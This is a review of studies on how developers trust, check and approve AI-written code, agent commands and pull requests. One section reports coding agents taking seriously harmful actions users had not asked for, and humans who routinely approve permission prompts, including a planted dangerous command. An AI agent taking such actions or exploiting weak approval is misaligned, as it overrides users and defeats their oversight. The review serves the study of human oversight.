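Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, showed 173 programmers AI-generated JavaScript with or without comments, then measured how similar the programmers' own submissions were to it. The comments significantly affected how much of the code programmers adopted, regardless of their expertise. This is good evidence that presentation affects acceptance, though adopting code because it is easier to understand isn't necessarily a mistake.

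Other cues can also mislead programmers. One participant in Perry and colleagues' study trusted the assistant because "it used library functions". Using a library is usually sensible, but in the signing task the assistant often chose libraries whose own documentation warned that they were insecure.

Running the code is a better check than reading it for signs of quality, but it finds only some kinds of error. Another participant in the signing task got code that crashed because a line was missing. The participant added the line, wrote tests, saw them pass and submitted an insecure answer. These checks had almost no chance of finding the flaw, so in the accept-or-check model, *d* was close to zero for security errors and much higher for crashes. A programmer who doesn't distinguish between kinds of checks may take success at finding crashes as evidence that the code is secure.

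### Security comes after working code

Developers may also know about a risk but not think of it at the right moment. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026), 15 professional developers discussed security in an interview and then did security-relevant tasks with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of them mentioned security requirements in their first prompt, even those who had just described the relevant weakness. The paper argues that AI moves security thinking from writing code to reviewing it, where it competes with time pressure.

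The omission is striking because the interview had just reminded participants of the subject. It is weaker evidence that AI caused the shift, because nobody did the tasks without AI and developers may always have put working code first. Participants also trusted routine and security-critical code about equally. Their years of work before AI tools arrived did not reliably predict how secure their code was.

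Mousavi and colleagues saw much the same thing in a larger group. They told all 44 developers that their code would be assessed for security, but only seven mentioned security in their prompts, and five of those copied the words from the task description. One of the other two waited until the Gmail program worked, then asked Copilot to review its security. Copilot recommended safer storage for the access credentials, among other things, but the developer finished the task without changing the code.

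Bappy and colleagues describe an experiment by Serafini and colleagues in which developers often trusted insecure suggestions from a manipulated version of ChatGPT, such as protecting data with the outdated MD5 algorithm. Security guidelines and prompts to think about security reduced the developers' use of insecure code.

### Confidence without better checks

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) found little sign that scientists who write code were more confident in AI-generated code when they had checked it better. Without that link, developers may not realise when they are taking a risk. The study analysed 527 written accounts from a 2025 survey, each describing one task the respondent had done with AI and how they had judged the result.

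The most common check was running the code, which respondents mentioned in 52.8% of accounts. Only 3% of accounts mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned a review by another person. Respondents' confidence in their evaluation was not reliably related to the checks they described. It was more closely related to their confidence in the AI and in their own ability to do the task without it. Less experienced programmers had more confidence in the AI than in themselves, and experienced programmers had more confidence in themselves than in the AI, but both groups reported similar checks.

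These results come from what people chose to write about one task they remembered. Someone who ran a test suite may not have mentioned it, and a glance at a chart may be a good enough check for a plotting script. The lack of a relationship therefore doesn't prove that people's confidence was wrong. But it does mean that a colleague who hears "I'm sure I checked it properly" may learn more about the speaker's general confidence than about the check.

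AI gives developers more unfamiliar code to verify, so they could spend more time checking and still miss more errors. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of 76 developers, found that those who used AI focused more on evaluating and verifying results than those who worked without it. But the researchers put people who rarely or never used AI in the second group, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

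### First experiences with an assistant

Trust in an assistant often starts with a few early successes. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71 computer science students before a lecture on GitHub Copilot, at the end of the lecture and after a ten-day project with it. About half had never used Copilot before. Average trust rose over the study. Students whose trust grew mentioned seeing Copilot produce correct code and learning how it worked, while wrong suggestions were a main reason for trusting it less. After the project, students stressed that Copilot needs a competent programmer to correct it.

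Learning from results in this way is sensible, but students can learn only from the errors they notice. Suppose an assistant gets 80 of every 100 tasks right, and a student spots 5 of the first 20 errors. The assistant seems to her to be right 95% of the time. If she then checks less and spots only 2 of the next 20, it seems to be right 98% of the time, although it hasn't improved. Shah and colleagues didn't test whether trust builds on itself like this. They measured students' attitudes, not what students accepted, and part of the rise they measured may have come from the lecture, in which the instructor demonstrated Copilot's features and solved a task with it.

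Habits of acceptance show up in industrial data. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* analyses 66,329 interactions, in which suggestions were more likely to be accepted if the developer and the project had accepted more in the past. This could reflect growing trust, but some developers may just do work that the assistant handles well.

### Misjudging speed and skill

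Developers can misjudge even something as familiar as how long a task takes. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks from their own projects, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

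METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, and 4% less for the new recruits. Both confidence intervals for the change in time include zero (−38% to +9% and −15% to +9%). The true gain was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks for the same reason. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up substantially, unlike those of early 2025.

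The slowdown is therefore out of date, but the misjudgement is still informative. The developers in the first trial were experts in their own projects, yet they thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. METR measured time, not errors, so the trial doesn't show that they accepted bad code. But a developer who underestimates the time she spends checking and repairing AI code will overestimate how much she gains by using it.

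Developers may also misjudge their ability to find errors, particularly if they learned a subject with AI. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 52 mostly junior software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar Python library, half of them with an AI assistant. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz straight afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can recognise wrong code and explain the fault.

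People who asked the assistant for explanations tended to score better than those who had it do the work, but participants chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been more eager to learn. The experiment measured what people learned in about an hour, so it doesn't show that experienced developers lose skills they already have. It does suggest that developers who use AI in an area new to them rely on it most for the code in which they are least able to find errors.

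### Mistakes and reasonable gambles

Skipping a check can be a reasonable risk, even when the code turns out to be wrong. The experiments make that risk more attractive. Perry and colleagues gave participants a $30 gift card, Mousavi and colleagues paid 100 Australian dollars even for incomplete programs, and no attacker was going to exploit the code. Someone who skipped a security check in these studies might be more careful with a bank's software.

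People's beliefs about their code help separate gambles from mistakes, because someone who gambles knows the code could be wrong. One of Perry and colleagues' participants, unsure about a detail of the encryption key, decided, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now". That gamble was reasonable if the participant did test the code later. But most of Mousavi and colleagues' participants said their insecure code was secure, and low stakes can't explain why they believed that.

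Whether the participants should have checked depends on what a check could have found. After the experiment, the researchers returned to 38 of the saved chats and asked Copilot to review the code and improve it "based on security best practices". In the connection task, Copilot corrected the outdated encryption standard in 13 of 14 cases. Suppose the request takes one minute and, as in the earlier example, an unnoticed flaw wastes 180 minutes more than one found early. The developer should make the request unless she is more than 99.4% sure that the code is free of this flaw. Since all the participants knew that the researchers would assess security, skipping such a quick check looks like a mistake.

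In the Gmail task, the same request had no effect on three flaws present in every program, including a missing safeguard against intercepted login codes. For those flaws, *d* was zero, so a developer lost nothing by skipping the request. She would have needed to know the login protocol well to find these flaws, or spend much longer than a minute looking up its current security guidance.

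## How do developers decide whether to approve a coding agent's work?

A developer who uses a coding agent may allow or refuse dozens of individual commands, usually within seconds each, before anyone decides whether to merge the finished change. Developers allow nearly every command, but many say they are stricter with pull requests from AI than with those from people.

### Allowing a single command

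The largest set of figures on commands comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. About 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

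Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people click through by reflex, but the rate alone can't show this. If one request in 200 is harmful, a user who refuses exactly the harmful ones approves 99.5% of requests, which is close to the 100% of a user who approves everything without reading it.

A better test is to show people a command they should refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check stopped 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers had allowed, while testers stopped six that the check had missed.

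The share of testers who refused the dangerous command fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with *approval fatigue*, in which people pay less attention to each request because there are so many. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these rates compare different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. Fatigue also can't be the main reason testers allowed the command, since about 83% did so even early in a session.

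Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check the default for most users, so it had an interest in finding a large difference. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had nothing of their own to lose. Developers may look harder at a command that could delete their own files, so 13.6% is probably too low an estimate for real projects, though the study can't show by how much. It also doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, so we can't measure how well they told harmful commands from harmless ones.

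Anthropic's usage data show that harmful actions also get through manual approval in people's own work. Among sessions the company's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. People choose which mode to use, and may choose differently for different tasks, so the gap isn't a clean measure of human judgement.

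### When people do refuse requests

People can do much better than the testers did. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 34 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel, allowing or refusing each of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants blocked 59.6% of these and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

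Participants had a far easier job than developers in a coding session. They saw only 18 prompts, each describing an action in plain words. More than a third of the prompts should have been refused, so a participant who had just refused one had good reason to read the next. Judging requests was also the participants' only task, whereas Anthropic's testers were trying to get coding work done.

People who want to be asked before an assistant acts may still approve actions that go too far. Another 35 people in Yan's study first set standing rules for types of action, such as spending money, and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant then asked them about actions that went too far, they approved 67%, compared with 40% among people who had set no rules. Yan assigned some participants to the rules group without randomising, so the rules may not explain the whole difference.

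Coding agents' permission prompts are also hard to judge. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most permission prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, which gives very little information. Plans and displays of changed lines give the most. This may help explain why Claude Code users reject so many more plans than commands. Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for a different approach, so the 39% rejection rate doesn't mean users found 39% of plans dangerous.

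Even careful reading of some commands won't reveal what they do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review had contributed to the incident in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt had not made the command's effects clear. One example is "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. A developer who reads only that line, without opening the script, learns almost nothing useful, so *d* is close to zero in the accept-or-check model.

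### What developers say about permission requests

Developers say they are fairly selective about what they approve. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then ran a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permissions. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at unexpected requests.

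This is a sensible way to divide attention, but a developer has to read a request to notice that it is risky or unexpected. If she has stopped reading requests, she won't notice the dangerous commands she means to examine. This could explain how developers can sincerely describe themselves as careful with risky commands while most of Anthropic's testers approved one.

Reading every prompt also takes time. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of using an agent to work faster. Suppose a prompt takes 5 seconds to read, a harmful command wastes 10 hours, and reading catches half of the harmful commands. Reading then saves time overall if more than one command in 3,600 is harmful. If the developer is so tired that reading catches only one harmful command in 20, it saves time only if more than one command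 in 360 is harmful. Fatigue therefore makes reading less useful as well as less likely. The time a harmful command wastes also depends on what the agent can access. In a folder with backups, it may be a few minutes, and approving everything may be reasonable.

Developers who let an agent work without approving each step may still supervise it by interrupting when needed. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users more often let the agent continue without step-by-step approval but also interrupted it more often when something seemed unusual. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, and 52.3% said they check the result once it has finished. A check at the end can catch problems in code, but it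 is too late to stop a harmful command.

### Merging a finished change

A pull request gives the reviewer more to look at and usually more time. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, published in October 2026, Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries the same questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. Initial trust was lower for AI-written ones among 64.9% of respondents, and 61.1% wanted more evidence before approving them. The answers differed most on when to approve and what to do about remaining doubt:

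| Respondents' usual practice | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Approve once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve once they can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| If doubt remains: approve and record it | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| If doubt remains: ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| If doubt remains: block the change | 19.4% | 43.9% |

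The survey's questions about doubt described a part of the change that was probably right but that the reviewer couldn't verify in time. Blocking such code can be under-reliance or good judgement, depending on how often it fails and how much harm it does. The survey measured neither, so it shows that reviewers report more caution but not whether the amount is right.

A companion study shows that this caution depends on the type of change. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, asked the same 239 people how likely they would be to accept a change that had passed its automated tests, without asking for more explanation. These are the shares who answered "likely" or "very likely":

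| Type of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Additional tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Restructuring without changing behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance improvement | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Code that runs several operations at once | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex new feature | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

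The gap between reviewers' trust in human and AI changes that pass tests is largest for restructuring. Whoever restructures code claims that the program behaves as before, but tests can confirm this only for the behaviour they cover. Reviewers seem willing to trust a person's claim about the rest more often than an AI's. For security-sensitive code, they accept almost no changes based on passing tests, whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

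These gaps are probably larger than the true effect of authorship. The question about AI always came second and asked specifically about additional human explanation, so respondents may have answered it more strictly. The researchers treat the gaps as upper limits on the effect.

### How much agent-written code do people review?

Records from GitHub, a site where developers share and review code, show less human review than the surveys might suggest. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in projects with at least 100 stars (a measure of popularity on GitHub). They found no recorded review for 61.4%. They also compared agents' and people's pull requests within a set of shared projects. Their counts give the following shares:

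| Recorded review | Agents, all projects | Agents, shared projects | People, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| By AI only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| By people and AI | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| By people only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |

In the shared projects, 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of people's had at least one human reviewer. The 61.4% figure therefore partly reflects which projects receive agents' pull requests, and isn't good evidence that reviewers neglect agents' code in particular.

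About a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests in these projects were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. A developer may write such a comment after reading the code carefully or without reading it at all. A lack of comments doesn't prove that nobody checked the code, because a developer may have read it in her editor before opening the pull request.

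*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) covers only merged pull requests. In mid-2025, over half of the agents' pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for people's pull requests. But for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who invoked the agent. The comparable figure for people's pull requests was 21.5%.

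Agents' pull requests have a higher rate of independent review than people's if researchers count the developer who requested the code as a reviewer, but a lower rate if they count her as an author checking her own work. Neither classification is obviously wrong, because she didn't write the code, but she wrote the request and may share the agent's misunderstanding of what the code should do.

### Do reviewers become less careful?

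Reviewers approve a larger share of agents' pull requests as they review more of them. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agents' pull requests during about seven months of 2025. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The share requesting changes halved, from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of reviews.

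Approval of agents' pull requests rose over those months while approval of people's pull requests in the same projects fell, so general leniency doesn't explain the rise. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up, also found that approval of agents' pull requests was rising, but it found no clear trend for people's.

Yu and colleagues think habituation is a better explanation than justified trust, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely as before. But under the accept-or-check model, reviewers should check an agent's code less as it becomes more reliable. Better code also gives them less to comment on, even if they read every line.

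Approval was more closely related to how many reviews a person had done than to the date, which is evidence against better agents being the whole explanation. Habituation could be a cause, but reviewers could also learn from experience which changes an agent handles well. Researchers would need to know how many of the approved changes were faulty to distinguish the two, and Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality.

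Yu and colleagues' result and Agarwal and colleagues' finding that human review became more common could both be true, although they seem to conflict. Agarwal and colleagues measured whether anyone reviewed a merged change, while Yu and colleagues measured what reviewers decided. A project could require human review of every pull request from an agent while its reviewers become quicker to approve.

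### Stated caution and observed approval

By June 2025, reviewers in Yu and colleagues' data were approving agents' pull requests about 10 percentage points more often than people's. This seems to conflict with a survey in which most respondents said they demand more evidence from AI. But the two sources cover different people, and the survey was published more than a year after those reviews. Developers may also have given agents easier tasks, in which case reviewers could be stricter with agents and still approve more of their work.

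Some of the gap may also come from relying on self-reports. Paired questions about people and AI encourage respondents to think about how the two should differ, which they may not do during an ordinary review. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, labelling code as AI-written made no clear difference to whether reviewers accepted it. The surveys are therefore better evidence of what reviewers consider good practice than of what they actually do.

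The gap between developers' stated caution and what they approve is more worrying for commands than for pull requests. A high approval rate for pull requests could mean that the code is good, but Anthropic's testers approved clearly dangerous commands. The comparison is still imperfect, because the people who said they read prompts carefully were not the people who took the test.

### What reviewers use in place of model confidence

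Reviewers mostly report using cues they can inspect for themselves. The survey results that Rahman and colleagues published in *Plausible Is Not Enough* include no answer option for the model's own confidence, so we can't tell from them whether reviewers would find it useful. Some would probably discount it. One respondent wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code. LLMs tend to be over optimistic."

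Tests remain important, although fewer reviewers accept them as sufficient. When checking complicated logic, 65.0% of reviewers said they run or inspect the tests for AI-written changes, compared with 52.1% for changes written by people. It makes sense to inspect tests closely but not to approve a change because of them alone. An agent may have written both the code and the tests, so if it misunderstood the task, the tests may pass even though the code does the wrong thing.

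The size of the change influenced initial trust in AI-written pull requests for 57.7% of respondents, and in human-written ones for 45.0%. Smaller changes take less time to check and have fewer places where a reviewer could miss an error, though they can still be wrong. In the companion study, 51.0% said they put off or skip very large AI-written pull requests that the submitter hasn't clearly divided into parts, and 64.9% said they do so when the description is vague and generic.

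When reviewers approved AI-written code, they most often relied on their own reasoning. This can catch a mistake that the agent repeated in its tests and explanation, but it takes effort, and reviewers accept more wrong code when the code is complex. About a fifth of respondents said they rewrite part of the complicated logic themselves to check it, roughly twice as many as do so for code written by people. They can then compare their version with the agent's, but the rewriting uses up some of the time the agent saved.

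Reviewers also look for a person who is responsible for the code. When a person had written the pull request, the most common influence on respondents' initial trust was the author's track record (77.9%). When AI had written it, 57.5% chose the expertise of the person who had prompted the AI, compared with 32.3% who chose the tool's reputation. Unclear ownership was a reason to pause the review for 29.3% of respondents when AI had written the code, twice the share for code written by people.

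In the survey, 33.9% of respondents said a statement such as "I can explain and maintain this change" was among the most useful things to receive with an AI-written pull request, compared with 16.3% for pull requests written by people. The share who chose a named maintenance owner was nearly the same for both kinds of pull request.

Such a statement is easy to make, and is good evidence only if the person has examined the code. Reviewers seem to doubt that the person has. When they don't understand complicated logic, 70.9% ask the author for clarification if a human wrote the code, but only 50.0% ask the person who prompted the AI if an AI wrote it. In 40.1% of the agents' pull requests studied by Agarwal and colleagues, the developer who invoked the agent was also the only reviewer. The developer's name then shows who is responsible for the change, but nobody else has checked whether it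 works.

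## Does making code easier to check work better than showing confidence?

A confidence value can tell a developer which code to check, but she still has to check it. A tool could instead make the check quicker or more likely to find an error, for example by showing what the code does when it runs. That should help most if people accept wrong answers mainly because checking them is too much work.

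Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that this is often the reason. In their account, people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right, and they over-rely when checking doesn't seem worth the effort. An explanation therefore reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking easier. In many earlier experiments, checking the AI's explanation took about as much effort as doing the task alone, which could be why explanations often failed to help. The accept-or-check model uses similar factors to work out what a developer should do, whereas this account predicts what people will do.

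### Varying the cost of a check

The researchers tested their account with mazes because they could control their difficulty. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of each maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route, which passed through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of wrong suggestions that participants accepted.

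| What the researchers varied | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the maze, with or without a drawn route | 340 | The route reduced over-reliance in large mazes, but not in small or medium ones |
| A drawn route or a written list of moves ("left, up, right") | 340 | Over-reliance was lower with the drawn route in medium and large mazes |
| How obvious the AI's error was in large mazes | 286 | Over-reliance was lowest when the error was most obvious |
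| A bonus of $0.01 or $0.50 for each solved maze | 114 | Over-reliance was lower with the larger bonus |

(Some participants count towards more than one row.) The researchers had expected the drawn route to help in medium mazes too, but it didn't, so the account predicts the direction of the effect better than the point at which it starts. The written moves described the same route as the drawing but were no better than no explanation.

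In the version with the most obvious errors, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. But only 15 people saw that version. Also, an AI that could mark its own errors so reliably could correct them.

In a fifth study, 76 people gave up more credits for explanations that saved them more effort. They could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer for solving it with an explanation as well. They gave up about 17 more credits for a drawn route in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a drawn route than for written moves.

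The same people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a right answer earned them a larger bonus, which suggests that over-reliance isn't just a fixed habit. But a maze has one right answer, and nothing serious depends on it. Vasconcelos and colleagues leave open whether the results apply to high-stakes decisions or to generated content such as code.

### Explanations that let people verify

Drawing on earlier literature, Fok and Weld similarly argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. They compare this to computer science problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. For example, finding a way through a large maze takes a long search, but following a drawn route takes seconds.

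Many explanations describe what influenced the AI, which is less useful. In one example, an AI wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The highlights make the classification look reasonable, but the reader has to finish the review to learn that the reviewer thought the film was terrible. An explanation can let people check an answer without showing how the AI reached it. A drawn route to an exit would be just as useful if the AI had found the exit in some other way.

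Verification can also work in only one direction. A valid route through a maze proves that the maze has a way out, but an invalid route doesn't prove that there is none. Tests have the opposite limitation. A failing test shows that the code is wrong, provided the test itself is right, but a passing test covers only the cases it runs.

The evidence needed to verify an answer also depends on the question. A route to one exit doesn't show that it is the nearest exit, and Fok and Weld suspect that people would need to see the shortest route to every exit. Similarly, a developer who times only the design the assistant chose can't tell whether it is the fastest of three. She also has to know what a right answer looks like, so an explanation of an unfamiliar login protocol may not help her find a flaw in it.

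### Making people think first

Another approach, called *cognitive forcing*, makes it harder to accept an answer without thinking, for example by asking people to commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested it with 199 people, who had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in photos of meals and choose a replacement for it. A simulated AI with 75% accuracy made suggestions and explained them.

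There were three forcing designs. Participants either answered first, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it. Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion immediately, and one of these also displayed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The results for picking the right ingredient were:

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted | – | 64% | 48% |
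| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right answers overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Rated complexity (1–5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance but didn't improve overall accuracy. The averages imply that when the AI was right, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67%. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, this loss nearly cancelled the gain from lower over-reliance. The three designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than a simple delay.

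Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones, but not as more mentally demanding. Buçinca and colleagues also report that people liked the most effective designs least. They base this on correlations between ratings and performance, but average trust and preference were not significantly lower with forcing. On the full task, which included choosing the replacement, forcing significantly improved decisions about wrong suggestions only among people who enjoy demanding thinking.

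Forcing is impractical for inline completions, for the same reason as hiding a confidence score until the developer has rated the code. But for a pull request, a tool could ask the reviewer to list the risky cases before showing the agent's description.

### Seeing code run and answering questions about it

The most obvious way to check code is to run it, and a tool can make that easier. Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, built an editor that continuously shows the values a program computes at each line, so the developer doesn't have to run the program or add print statements. In the experiment, 17 people, mostly students, chose among five AI suggestions in each of two tasks. Eight had the live display, and the other nine had to run the code themselves.

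All six failures to judge the suggestions correctly were in the group without the display. In three of them, people accepted code that was meant to find the most common pair of letters in a text but handled ties wrongly. One of these people never ran the code. Another relied partly on an incorrect comment that the code resolved ties alphabetically. In the other three, people ran out of time before working out which suggestions were right.

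The cost-benefit account predicts this pattern, but the difference between the groups wasn't significant in either task (p = 0.206 for both). The abstract's conclusion that live display can reduce over-reliance and under-reliance is therefore stronger than the evidence supports. The groups did differ significantly in how they checked. In one task, people with the display spent 14% of their time in the panel that listed the suggestions, compared with 30% for the others.

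People still have to notice what the values mean. O'Brien and colleagues cite studies of people analysing data with AI, in which looking over the data sometimes worked as a check and sometimes made people overconfident in wrong results.

A tool can also ask the developer about specific cases before it shows her any code. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a function that should recognise lowercase letters joined with an underscore. The tool asks whether "aa_bb_cc" should count. If the developer says no, the tool discards every candidate program that accepts this text.

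The tool runs generated tests on all the candidates and asks about the test that divides them most evenly. If eight candidates remain and four pass a test, either answer eliminates four. Three questions like this would leave one candidate.

In a study with 15 programmers, people using this method were significantly more likely to judge AI-generated code correctly, and they reported less mental effort. In a larger test without human participants, the method raised the share of problems solved on the first attempt by an average of 46 percentage points within five questions. But the simulated user in that test took every answer from a correct solution, while a real developer may answer a question wrongly and eliminate the right program. A developer who answers each question correctly 90% of the time will answer three in a row correctly only 73% of the time.

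### Can programmers judge an AI's assertions?

An *assertion* is a line of code that states what must be true, such as "the result is sorted", and raises an error if it isn't. Reading one short assertion should be easier than reading a whole function, so some researchers have proposed that developers review AI-generated assertions instead of the code. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested how well developers judge such assertions in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*.

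The researchers recruited 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers. Each programmer saw up to ten functions, each with a description and an assertion, and had to assume the function was right. For each of 26 functions, the researchers had one correct assertion and one incorrect assertion that would reject some correct results.

| | Correct assertions | Incorrect assertions |
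|---|---|---|
| Judged accurately | 73.9% | 49.0% |
| Average time when judged accurately | 103 seconds | 123 seconds |
| Average time when judged wrongly | 108 seconds | 97 seconds |

Average confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both kinds of assertion, whether or not the participant had judged them accurately. Neither programming experience nor experience with language models predicted accuracy.

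The largest gap was for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, without duplicates. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right result is [1], but the incorrect assertion expected [1, 1]. Only 10% of participants recognised that this assertion was wrong, while 92% recognised that the correct one was right.

Participants were somewhat able to tell correct assertions from incorrect ones, accepting 74% of the correct ones and 51% of the incorrect ones. But their approval still isn't very informative. Suppose 80 of every 100 generated assertions are correct. Reviewers with these acceptance rates would approve about 59 correct assertions and 10 incorrect ones, so an approved assertion would be right 85% of the time, compared with 80% before review. About two thirds of the assertions they rejected would be correct.

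The researchers also varied the comments that explained the assertions. A comment could match the assertion exactly, add a condition, leave one out, do both, or be absent. Comments didn't improve accuracy overall, and even exact ones were not significantly better than none. Checking took about 114 seconds with an exact comment and 94 without one.

Comments that left out a condition were the most misleading. The odds of a correct judgement were 42% lower with them than with exact comments (p = 0.037), and confidence was higher than with no comment (4.25 compared with 3.99, p = 0.005). Accuracy was also lower than with no comment (54.3% compared with 62.7%), but Kaufman and colleagues describe this difference as anecdotal. The evidence that a poor explanation is worse than a good one is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is worse than none.

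To find out how people reach these judgements, the researchers asked ten more developers to think aloud about five functions each. Many compared the assertion with the description, one condition at a time. They often looked for an example that would break the assertion, but usually only after they suspected an error. They relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of the 50 cases and were wrong in seven of those.

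The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and newer models probably make fewer such mistakes. But the remaining mistakes wouldn't necessarily be easier to spot, and reviewers who rarely see a wrong assertion may check less carefully.

An AI-generated checking aid is therefore another output the developer has to judge. Running it can help. If she runs the function and the incorrect assertion on a list with duplicates, they will conflict, and she will at least know that one of them is wrong. An assertion that is correct but checks too little is harder to catch because it never raises a false alarm. For example, one assertion in the paper, written for a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are close together, checks nothing when the function reports that none are. Participants' ratings of how complete an assertion was correlated only weakly (0.18) with how many bugs it could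 detect.

### Reviewing large changes in layers

When a change spans many files, much of the reviewer's work is deciding where to look. In the workshops by Gullstrand Heander and colleagues, practitioners designed a three-level review process. The reviewer first sees an overview of the whole change, with diagrams and an AI-written tour of the reasoning behind it. She then examines individual files, with markers showing which are risky to change, and finally reviews the code in small chunks.

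The 43 practitioners who watched the demonstration rated the chunks highest, at 3.91 out of 5, followed by the file level at 3.69 and the overview at 3.50. About half (52%) expected the tool to make it easier to judge whether code was trustworthy.

The chunks and the signs of risk, which reflect how rarely developers have edited a file, depend little on an AI's judgement. But the tour is an AI explanation, so it could mislead reviewers as the incomplete comments did in the assertion experiment. The design also includes an AI "judge" that marks possible problems with red, yellow and green lights, which are in effect a displayed confidence value. The researchers acknowledge that the judge has the same weaknesses as the AI that wrote the code, and recommend presenting its verdicts as probabilities.

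### Easier checks compared with confidence values

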